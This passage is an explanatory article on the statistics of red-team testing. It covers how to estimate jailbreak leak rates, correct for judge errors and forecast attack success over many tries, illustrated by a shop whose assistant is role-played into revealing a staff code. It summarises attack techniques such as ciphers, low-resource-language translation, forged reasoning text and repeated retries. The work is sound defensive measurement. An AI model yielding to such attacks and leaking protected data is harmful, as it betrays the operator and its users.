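A kind that came up only once has barely been tested. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing methods to deployed machine learning systems, therefore sets a minimum number of examples for each kind and measures the total probability of the kinds with fewer.

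### Prompts the generator never writes

The Good–Turing estimate applies only to what this generator can produce under these instructions. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzing results, which hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the shop's generator has zero probability of writing about a forgetful manager, a million more draws would not reveal that story.

A narrow generator even makes the estimate look better. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. In early experiments with only one model to attack, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies. In a sample from such an attacker, soon almost no kind of attack would appear only once, and the estimated probability of an unseen kind would fall toward zero because the attacker had stopped exploring.

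Different instructions might elicit more attack strategies. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses related methods to estimate how much of language models' knowledge is missing from their answers, for example when they are asked about mathematical theorems. It finds that they typically express only 20 to 50 percent of their estimated knowledge. If the same is true of attack strategies, the generator may be able to produce many that the tester's instructions do not elicit.

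The 3 percent is also no reason to adjust the leak rate for the generator's own role-plays, because the random draws already gave rare kinds a fair chance of selection. The unseen kinds matter when the shop applies its results to people whose habits differ from the generator's. A story that the generator writes once in 1,000 tries could be the one that spreads on a forum. To find out what lies outside the generator's range, the tester needs prompts from another source.

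### Holding back some discovered jailbreaks

One outside source is the set of jailbreaks people have already found. Suppose the shop knows of 12 different staff-training jailbreaks. The tester uses two as seed prompts and hides the other ten from the generator and from whoever writes its instructions. After the generator writes its 400 role-plays, a reviewer uses the same sorting rule as before to count how many of the ten hidden kinds appear among them, even if the wording differs.

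If the generator reached seven of the ten, the estimated reach is 70 percent, but with so few jailbreaks the true figure could plausibly be from 35 to 93 percent. Even if it reached all ten, the tester could only conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that it reaches at least 74 percent of such discoveries. The three misses may be more useful than the percentage, because they show what kind of story the instructions fail to elicit. The tester can add them to the seed prompts, but can't then use them to check the improved generator.

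This differs from testing a defense on unfamiliar attacks. Peng and colleagues did that with their altered attacks, and Wallace and colleagues did it by holding back whole classes of attack when they tested GPT-5.6. Both groups tested whether the defense could stop the attacks, not whether a generator could write them.

Discovered jailbreaks have their own biases. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on good sources: a bug bounty, expert testers at the British and American government AI safety institutes, and published research. Yet 19 of its 28 jailbreaks use ciphers, so a generator that was good only at ciphers could cover about two thirds of the collection. The generator may also have learned published jailbreaks in training, so recent, unpublished discoveries make a fairer check.

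People and automated methods tend to miss different attacks, so each is a useful check on the other. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often fail to find the unnatural but effective strings that automated searches uncover. GPT-Red succeeded more often than human testers in one comparison, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses.

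### Comparing two teams

The tester can also ask two teams to search separately and see how much their discoveries overlap. Ecologists call this capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If most of it is, the first catch probably included most of the population.

Suppose team A finds a kinds of working role-play, team B finds b kinds, and m kinds appear on both lists. If the searches are independent, the share of B's discoveries that A also made, m/b, should be about the same as the share of all kinds that A found, a/N. The estimated total is therefore

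N ≈ ab / m.

If team A finds 20 kinds, team B finds 15, and 10 kinds appear in both sets, the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 remain. If only 3 kinds appear in both sets, the total is about 100, and the teams have found less than a third.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a kind that A found than one that A missed. This is rarely true of jailbreaks, because some are easier to think of. Suppose there are 60 kinds, 20 easy and 40 hard, and each team finds 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each team finds about 22 kinds, and about 17 of those are the same. The formula gives a total of about 29, less than half the true number. The teams would appear to have found nearly every kind when they had missed more than half.

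Teams that read the same forums or use the same language model share even more blind spots. One trick GPT-Red discovered, planting text that looks like the target model's own reasoning, also appeared in another group's work at about the same time. That could mean few such tricks remain, or only that this one had become easy to find.

The estimated total can also be too high. If the shop tells one team to try emotional stories and the other to try technical ones, they will overlap less than independent teams would. The shop should give both teams the same broad task, keep them from sharing results, and choose people and models with different backgrounds. Some kinds of role-play will still be easier to find than others, so the tester should interpret a large overlap cautiously. A small overlap between teams with the same task is strong evidence that many kinds remain unfound.

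## Calculating the failure rate and its uncertainty

The shop now measures the leak rate for the whole attack family of staff-training role-plays. The tester draws 50 of the 400 role-plays at random, uses the generator to write 20 variants of each, and sends each of the 1,000 prompts to the assistant once. The judge, this time a language model, labels 120 replies as revealing the code, so the measured leak rate is 12 percent.

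Another 1,000 prompts would probably give a slightly different count. If the results were independent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, would be

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) = 1.03 percentage points.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 12 percent plus or minus 2.0 points. If the tester repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true rate. But these results are not independent, and the judge makes mistakes. Allowing for both makes the margin more than three times as wide.

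### Twenty variants of one story

Suppose the 120 leaks came from these role-plays:

| Number of role-plays | Leaks among the 20 variants of each | Total leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 44 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

Variants of one role-play tend to give the same result, so the twentieth adds much less information than a new role-play would. The 20 variants form a cluster, and the correlation within it, ρ, is 0 if their results are no more alike than those of variants of different role-plays, and 1 if their results are always the same. In this table, ρ is about 0.3.

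Each result shares its cluster with 19 others, and each of those pairs adds to the variance of the total. The variance therefore grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7,

where m is the number of variants per cluster. The 1,000 results contain as much information as 1,000 / 6.7, or about 149, independent ones. The margin grows by the square root of 6.7, from 2.0 to 5.2 points, and the interval runs from 6.8 to 17.2 percent. With a correlation of 0.05 the margin would be 2.8 points, and with a correlation of 1 it would be 9.0.

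The tester can get the same margin without calculating ρ. Because the clusters are of equal size, the tester can treat the 50 leak rates as the data. Their standard deviation is 18.8 points, and dividing it by √50 gives a standard error of 2.7 points. For clusters of unequal size, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE₀ is the simple standard error, n is the number of results, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different results from the same cluster.

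Miller applied this formula to results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On a test of 250 math problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On another reading test, it was only 10 percent larger. These results show that the correlation varies too much to guess, but they come from ordinary benchmarks and don't show what correlation to expect among jailbreaks. *evalci* (2026) describes a free library that does the calculation, using decades-old statistical methods to turn a table of individual results into a confidence interval.

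### New role-plays or more replies

If 5.2 points is too wide a margin, the tester can add new role-plays, more variants of the existing ones, or more replies to each prompt. The table shows how much each would narrow the margin if the leak rate and correlation stayed the same.

| Test | Replies | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 role-plays, 20 variants each | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| The same prompts, two replies each | 2,000 | 5.1 points at best |
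| 50 role-plays, 40 variants each | 2,000 | 5.1 points |
| 100 role-plays, 20 variants each | 2,000 | 3.7 points |
| 400 role-plays, one prompt each | 400 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 role-plays, one prompt each | 1,000 | 2.0 points |

The tester would have learned more about the attack family by sending all 400 original role-plays once than by sending 1,000 variants of 50 of them. Even unlimited replies to the existing prompts would leave a margin of error of at least 4.9 points, because they would provide no information about role-plays outside the 50.

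*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two sources of uncertainty in the failure rate. Data variance comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance comes from the randomness of the model's replies. Sampling more replies per question reduces only prediction variance. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows, for a related estimate, that the best way to divide a fixed number of replies is to sample one per prompt and use as many independent prompts as possible, provided that new prompts take no extra resources to obtain.

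New role-plays do cost something, because a person has to check that each one belongs to the family. A standard result in survey sampling gives the best number of variants per role-play as

m = √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ),

where c is the cost of a new role-play divided by the cost of one more variant. If a new role-play costs ten times as much, the tester should write about five variants of each. Twenty would make sense only if a new role-play cost about 170 times as much as a variant.

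Extra replies help more when the tester has no new prompts to add. In Miller's example, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Getting two replies to each question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and getting four cuts it by half, but more replies can never cut it by more than two thirds. Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to remove the randomness. In a similar example, doing so makes each question always succeed or always fail, which triples the variance between questions. The tester would also be measuring a different target system.

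Extra replies are also the right choice if the shop only wants to know how often these exact 1,000 prompts work. In that case, the choice of role-plays adds no uncertainty, and the margin is at most about 1.7 points. NIST warns that the usual formula gives needlessly wide intervals for a fixed set of questions, because it treats them as a sample from a larger set.

NIST also uses a statistical model to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models it tested averaged about 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks, one on judging whether logical arguments are valid and one on reading small tables. Their answers to the same question were less consistent on the logic task, while their scores varied more between questions on the table task. Repeating questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, and adding questions would reduce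 it more on the table task.

To compare two repairs, the tester should send the same prompts to both versions of the assistant and analyze the difference for each role-play. Suppose each version's leak rate has a margin of 5.2 points. With separate sets of prompts, the margin for the difference would be 7.4 points. With the same prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results, it would be

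√(5.2² + 5.2² − 2 × 0.5 × 5.2 × 5.2) = 5.2 points.

The gain costs nothing, and Miller expects it in most comparisons because different models tend to find the same questions hard.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The shop did not want to send its real staff code to an outside company, so it gives its judge only the assistant's reply, and the judge checks whether the reply reveals a staff code. The judge wrongly flags some replies that contain made-up codes and misses some in which the assistant spelled out the real code letter by letter.

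The true positive rate, T, is the share of real leaks that the judge flags. The false positive rate, F, is the share of other replies that it flags. If r is the true leak rate, the judge should flag

observed rate = T × r + F × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (observed rate − F) / (T − F).

With T = 0.90 and F = 0.05, the shop's 12 percent becomes (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 8.2 percent. Of the 1,000 replies, about 82 contain the real code, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the other 918, so more than a third of the reported leaks are false alarms.

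*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the shop's judge, false alarms and missed leaks cancel out at a true leak rate of 33 percent. Below that rate, there are more false alarms than missed leaks, and the judge would report a leak rate of 5 percent for an assistant that never leaked the code. Safety tests often measure low rates, which a small false positive rate distorts the most.

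The tester has to estimate T and F by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. Suppose people label 250 replies to staff-training role-plays and find 50 real leaks. The judge flagged 45 of those leaks and 10 of the other 200 replies. The tester can't choose only replies that the judge flagged, because the judge would then seem never to miss a leak.

Both error rates are estimates from small samples, so they add uncertainty of their own. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

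Var(r) = [ V + (1 − r)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + r² T(1 − T)/m₁ ] / (T − F)².

V is the variance of the observed rate, m₁ is the number of hand-labeled leaks, and m₀ is the number of other hand-labeled replies. Their V assumes independent replies, so the shop has to use the clustered one. The margin then grows as follows:

| Included in the calculation | Leak rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replies and a perfect judge | 12% | 2.0 points |
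| Clustering | 12% | 5.2 points |
| Clustering and the judge's errors, as if T and F were known exactly | 8.2% | 6.1 points |
| Clustering, the judge's errors and the uncertainty in T and F | 8.2% | 7.0 points |

The final interval runs from about 1 to 15 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty in the last step comes from F, because most replies contain no leak. Hand-labeling more replies without leaks would therefore narrow the interval most. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling about ten replies of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

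The tester can also find the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and people labeled 164 pairs to measure its error rates. A program then drew 82 scientific papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and kept each paper's pairs together. It also drew new error rates from the range consistent with the human labels and calculated the corrected rate. The program repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results formed the interval. The shop could do the same by drawing 50 role-plays at a time with all their variants.

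This correction works for rates per reply. If the tester instead counted a role-play as successful when any of its 20 variants got the code, the judge's false alarms would accumulate. At a 5 percent false positive rate, 64 percent of role-plays that never worked would be counted as successful. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, with 50 replies per request, a judge that is wrong on only 1 percent of harmless replies would count about 39.5 percent of requests as broken even if none were. A tester who reports a best-of-K rate therefore has to check the judge's verdicts on whole groups of replies.

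### Error rates from the wrong replies

The hand-labeled replies should come from the same attack family and the same target system as the test. Suppose the shop measured F as 5 percent on ordinary customer conversations, but the assistant makes up codes more often in role-plays, so F is 10 percent in the test. The corrected leak rate would then be 2.5 percent instead of 8.2 percent.

A judge's overall accuracy does not rule this out. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that correctly classifies 80 percent of the replies from each. The judge reports failure rates of 60 percent for one system and 46 percent for the other because it makes a different mix of mistakes on each. They also cite real cases. Two judges in one study often mistook a typical safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.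 Jailbreaks that add nonsense text may also lead models to give confused replies that judges count as successes.

Researchers disagree about how far a tester can reuse a judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid for a different mix of replies, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is really a success. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the errors also depend on which model wrote the reply. The judge's quality, J = T − F, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the correction divides by J, a weak judge magnifies every error. With a J of 0.3, the shop's 5.2-point margin would become 17 points even if T and F were known exactly.

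In one of Fiedler's simulations, the true difference between two models was 5 points and J was 0.3 for the first model. When J was 0.6 for the second, correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a worse estimate of the difference than no correction. Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on real exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and a comparison with shared error rates favored the less accurate model with high confidence.

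An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the hand-labeled rate and uses the judge to make it more precise:

r = h + λ(o₁ − o₂),

where h is the share of leaks that people found in their sample, o₁ is the share of replies that the judge flagged in the full test, o₂ is the share that it flagged in the hand-labeled sample, and λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. A version of this method held up much better than the shared correction in Fiedler's simulations. But Lee and colleagues point out that it can be biased when the hand-labeled replies have a different mix from the test.

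The shop can meet both sets of conditions by having people label a random sample of replies from the test itself for each version of the assistant. Where the differences in T and F are largest, the shop should trust the hand labels over any correction.

### The same attack at 96 percent and 2.7 percent

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can matter. They tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with three judges:

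- keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no refusal phrase from a list;
- a classifier trained on human preferences between replies;
- the language model Qwen3-30B, with written instructions to score whether a reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

One attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages with little training data, and translated the replies back into English. Over the 150 combinations of request and model, keyword matching counted 144 successes (96.0 percent), the classifier counted 94 (62.7 percent) and the model judge counted 4 (2.7 percent). This attack ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the model judge.

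The replies help to explain the gap. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request into English. Keyword matching counted these as successes because they contained no refusal, but they gave no harmful help.

The model judge was not always the strictest. For the science-fiction template, the classifier counted no successes and the model judge counted 56 of 150. Nguyen and colleagues did not check any of the judges against independent human labels, and some of the attacks used Qwen3-30B to develop their prompts. The 2.7 percent for the translation attack is thus not a verified rate, though it is more believable than the 96 percent. For the earlier test that sent each plain request 100 times, one author's informal reading put the success rate at about 42 percent of requests. This is much closer to the model judge's 50 percent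 than to keyword matching's 100 percent, which gives some support to the model judge.

If we treat the 150 results as independent, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 91 to 99 percent for keyword matching and 1 to 7 percent for the model judge. Testing more requests would narrow both intervals but would not close the gap between them. For this reason, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats the scoring method as a fixed choice and recommends reporting how the result changes under other reasonable choices.

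### Few failures, or none

The simple formula is unreliable when failures are very rare. If none of the 1,000 replies leaked the code, the formula would give a failure rate of 0 percent plus or minus 0, which would mean that the assistant could never leak the code.

The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, avoids this by calculating exact probabilities. For x failures in n independent draws, the upper bound is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would happen 2.5 percent of the time. The lower bound is the rate at which x or more would happen 2.5 percent of the time. For 120 failures in 1,000 draws, the interval is 10.0 to 14.2 percent, almost the same as the simple one. The two methods differ much more when failures are few.

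With no failures, only the upper bound matters, and the calculation is short. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 independent draws produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a stricter version that allows a 2.5 percent rather than 5 percent chance that the bound is too low, which raises the bound to 0.37 percent.

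The rule does not apply to 1,000 variants of 50 role-plays, because the variants are not independent draws. With no failures, the tester cannot estimate how strongly they are correlated, so the cautious choice is to count only 50 draws. This raises the upper bound from 0.30 percent, the figure for 1,000 independent draws, to 5.8 percent. The judge's errors matter less here, unless it misses most leaks. If it catches 90 percent of them, the bound for 1,000 independent draws rises only to 0.33 percent.

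Chaudhary and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson bounds in Lumos, their language for defining prompt distributions. They report with 95 percent confidence that the small model Qwen3 4B has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information under a stated distribution of adversarial prompts. A lower bound like this can help a company decide whether a problem is serious enough to fix.

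### A lower bound that is certain

Clopper–Pearson bounds can be wrong by chance, and their lower bound is zero when a test finds no failures. Nazeri and colleagues developed a method that gives a lower bound above zero for a single fixed prompt, without depending on chance.

Because a model writes one fragment at a time, its possible replies form a tree, with a branch for each possible next fragment. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. The method works in three steps:

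1. A program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm, guided by differences in the model's internal activity between harmful and harmless replies.
2. When a judge finds that a partial reply is already harmful, the program adds the probability of that branch to a running total and stops exploring it.
3. When the computing budget runs out, the total is the lower bound.

The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because it includes only harmful branches that the program has found. A poor search gives a looser lower bound, but still a correct one. This assumes that the judge is right and that nothing later in a reply can make it harmless again. A leaked staff code meets the second condition, since the assistant cannot take it back.

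In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies, and the Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2 percent. With the same budget of 1,000 generated fragments, the new method gave a proven lower bound of 0.00004 percent on the probability of a harmful reply. The budget was tiny, and the 5.2 percent bound corresponds to only about 70 sampled replies. The judge only checked for words from a short list, so both bounds apply to the chance of those words appearing, which may be higher than the chance of useful harmful help.

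The method therefore gives stronger proof that a failure is possible, and examples of it, but little information about how common it is, because the true probability could be 100,000 times the lower bound. The shop could not use the method anyway, because it requires the commercial model's internal activity and the probability of every fragment. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

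### Current guidance on error bars

Official guidance now recommends error bars, but mostly for tests of ability. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends reporting standard errors or intervals, running several trials per question, calculating how many questions the test needs, and checking automated judges against human verdicts on a representative sample. It excludes red teaming and tests of safeguards. It builds on a January draft from NIST, the US standards agency, which covers automated benchmarks and is described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

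Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions so that readers can see how much independent evidence there is. This advice applies to jailbreak tests too. The shop could report "8.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 15 percent, from 50 role-plays with 20 variants each, corrected with 250 hand-labeled replies".

### The distribution stays outside the interval

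All these intervals assume that the tester drew the prompts from the right distribution. The shop's test gives each of the 50 role-plays an equal share. Suppose that real attackers use the four most successful ones half the time and divide the rest of their attempts equally among the other 46. From the same results, before any correction for the judge, the leak rate would be

0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 8.3% = 32%.

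Thirty-two percent is far outside the interval of 6.8 to 17.2 percent, even though the tester calculated the interval correctly. Drawing 10,000 role-plays by the same rule would make the interval much narrower, but it would still not include 32 percent. To judge whether the equal shares are reasonable, the shop needs evidence about what attackers do, which it cannot get from its test results.

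## Estimating rare failures and the effect of many attempts

Two families of prompts can have the same 1 percent leak rate and still differ as much as the imaginary assistants A and B did. In the first family, every prompt makes the assistant reveal the staff code 1 percent of the time. In the second, 1 percent of the prompts always make it reveal the code, and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of success with the first family and a 1 percent chance with the second. If the attacker picks a new prompt at random for each of the 100 attempts, the chance is 63 percent with either family.

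With the same prompt every time, the chance of at least one success in K tries is the best-of-K rate given earlier, which depends on how much the elicitation probability p varies between prompts. With a new prompt every time, it is

1 − (1 − E[p])^K,

which depends only on E[p], the average over the family.

The shop's test of 50 role-plays shows how much this can matter. If the judge's verdicts are correct, 20 of the role-plays got the code with at least one of their 20 variants, so an attacker who picked one role-play and tried all its variants would have succeeded 40 percent of the time. An estimate based only on the average leak rate of 12 percent would have been 92 percent.

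### Chances too small to see by rerunning

Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful reply to the original wording, but a 28 percent chance with the riskiest rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the gap somewhat, but harmful replies did appear sooner when they sampled replies to the riskiest rewordings directly.

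Nobody can measure a 1 in 8 million chance by sending a prompt 1,000 times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as a range where plain sampling is infeasible. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They change the target's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, draw k replies from that version, and calculate

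p ≈ (1/k) Σ h × P(reply from target) / P(reply from unsafe version),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the target to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate chances of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

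It requires access to the model's internals, which the shop doesn't have. The shop can only resend its prompts, and 1,000 reruns without a leak would still be consistent with a 0.3 percent chance of a leak per run.

### Forecasting the most effective prompt

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a prompt that turns up once in 100,000. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast how dangerous such a prompt would be, even if no test prompt had produced a failure. It has five steps:

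1. Draw m test prompts from the population and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p to an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p). This puts very small probabilities on a usable scale: 1 in a million becomes −2.6, 1 percent becomes −1.5 and 50 percent becomes 0.4.
3. Rank the scores. About i in every m + 1 prompts in the population should score at least as high as the prompt ranked i-th in the test. Call this share S.
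4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, and the matching probability is p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score, plotted against that score, is nearly a straight line once the score is high enough.

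Suppose the line through the shop's ten highest scores gives 0.1 percent for the one-in-100 role-play and 1 percent for the one-in-1,000 role-play. Each tenfold increase in n then divides −log p by 1.5, so the forecast is 4.6 percent for the one-in-10,000 role-play and 13 percent for the one-in-100,000 role-play.

Jones and colleagues use these forecasts to estimate three kinds of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. For 100,000 of the shop's role-plays, the forecast is 13 percent.
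- **Behavior frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 13 percent, it is 1 in 100,000.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one reply, or 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

The total risk across many queries can be high even when the risk from the worst single query is low. If 100,000 prompts each had a 0.01 percent chance of getting the code, at least one leak would be almost certain.

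To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They compared this method with a simpler forecast that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ten.

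The line's average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, a factor of about 250, for the simpler bell curve forecast. The line underestimated the true risk 34 percent of the time, and the bell curve did so 72 percent of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was a factor of 50, but Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The probabilities were also tiny, because p was the chance that the model would write one exact harmful sentence. That chance is easy to compute but much lower than the chance of any harmful answer.

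Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, closer to what the shop could do. They sent 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 times each, or 500 times for some substances, and counted replies that contained a key ingredient. Their forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by 17 percentage points on average, but were right 75 percent of the time about whether that query would succeed in more than half of its tries. A tester who estimates p this way should rerun the ten highest-scoring prompts before fitting the line, to avoid the winner's curse.

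All these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, but this helps only while users keep behaving the same way.

Angell and colleagues also forecast worst-case risk. They estimated p for 30 percent of their 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the highest values among the rest. This was an easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both parts, and because the second part was little more than twice as large as the first. A harder test would keep all rewordings of a request in the same part, as the shop should do with the variants of a role-play.

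### Many tries at one request

Jones and colleagues ask what happens as the number of different prompts grows, but an attacker may instead keep trying to get one forbidden answer. In January 2026, Feng and colleagues proposed SABER, a method that predicts the attack success rate after many tries from a small number of tries per base request.

SABER assumes that success probabilities vary across base requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If the tries are independent, the share of requests that at least one of N tries breaks is

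ASR(N) = 1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β). The exponent α depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero. If α is 0.5, ten times as many tries will cut the share of unbroken requests by 68 percent. If it is 0.1, because many requests are very hard to break, the cut is only 21 percent.

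The tester tries each request n times, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that usually worked best also uses the ASR already measured after n tries:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 60 percent of the shop's role-plays get the code at least once in 100 tries, and α is 0.5. The forecast for 1,000 tries is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.5, or 87 percent.

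Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They used 100 tries per request to predict the attack success rate (ASR) after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that uses each request's observed success rate as its true one. The simpler method does badly because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 tries will never succeed.

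The ranking of attacks again changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack model did better on the first try than random changes to letters and capitalization. By the 15th try, the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93 percent of the requests, compared with 75 percent for the trained attack model.

SABER's basic formula always approaches 100 percent, so it implies enough tries will break any request. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which a share π of requests cannot be broken, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π. A short test isn't enough to show which version is right. A request that has survived 100 tries could have a success probability of zero or 1 in 10,000, and the difference would show only after thousands more tries.

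### Counting tries until the first failure

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends before every patient has had the event under study. They know only that those patients lasted at least until the end. Survival analysis uses this incomplete information instead of discarding it. For jailbreaks, time becomes the number of tries, and the basic quantity is the hazard:

h(t) = requests that break on try t / requests still unbroken before try t.

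The share of requests that survive t tries is then the product of (1 − h) over tries 1 through t. This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it can't be used to estimate survival beyond the number of tries tested.

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent 60 HarmBench requests to three small models, up to ten times each without changing the wording. Phi-3 Mini complied with 52 percent of the requests, Llama 3.2 3B with 10 percent and Qwen3 4B with 7 percent. The hazard fell over repeated attempts for Phi-3 Mini and was roughly constant for the other two, but they complied with only six and four requests, too few to show how the hazard changes.

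Topol suggests that high hazards in the first six tries may mark a period when the model's safeguards weaken, and that resetting the conversation could help. A simpler explanation is that the easy requests succeed first and the hard ones remain, which lowers the hazard even though the model has not changed. As far as the protocol shows, each try was a separate message, so the model had no memory of earlier ones. The hazard stays at 1 percent in the first of the two families at the start of this section, and drops from 1 percent to zero after one try in the second.

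SABER predicts the same decline. Under its Beta distribution, the hazard is

h(t) = α / (α + β + t − 1).

With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the first try has a 10 percent chance of success. After 100 failed tries on the same request, the next try has about a 0.5 percent chance.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, use survival analysis to set a lower bound L, for each new prompt, on the number of tries it takes to get an unsafe reply. They train a model to predict this number from the prompt's text, then adjust its predictions using prompts it has not seen. At a 90 percent setting, the first unsafe reply should come no earlier than try L for about 90 percent of new prompts. The shop could use such a bound to decide how many messages a customer may send before a person reviews the conversation.

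Unlike SABER or a simple success probability, this guarantee holds even if later tries depend on earlier ones. However, it covers new prompts on average, not each one, so the most dangerous prompts could all be among the 10 percent of exceptions. The tester also has to set the maximum number of tries for each prompt before seeing any replies, and the new prompts must come from the same distribution as the old ones.

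### The shape of the curve

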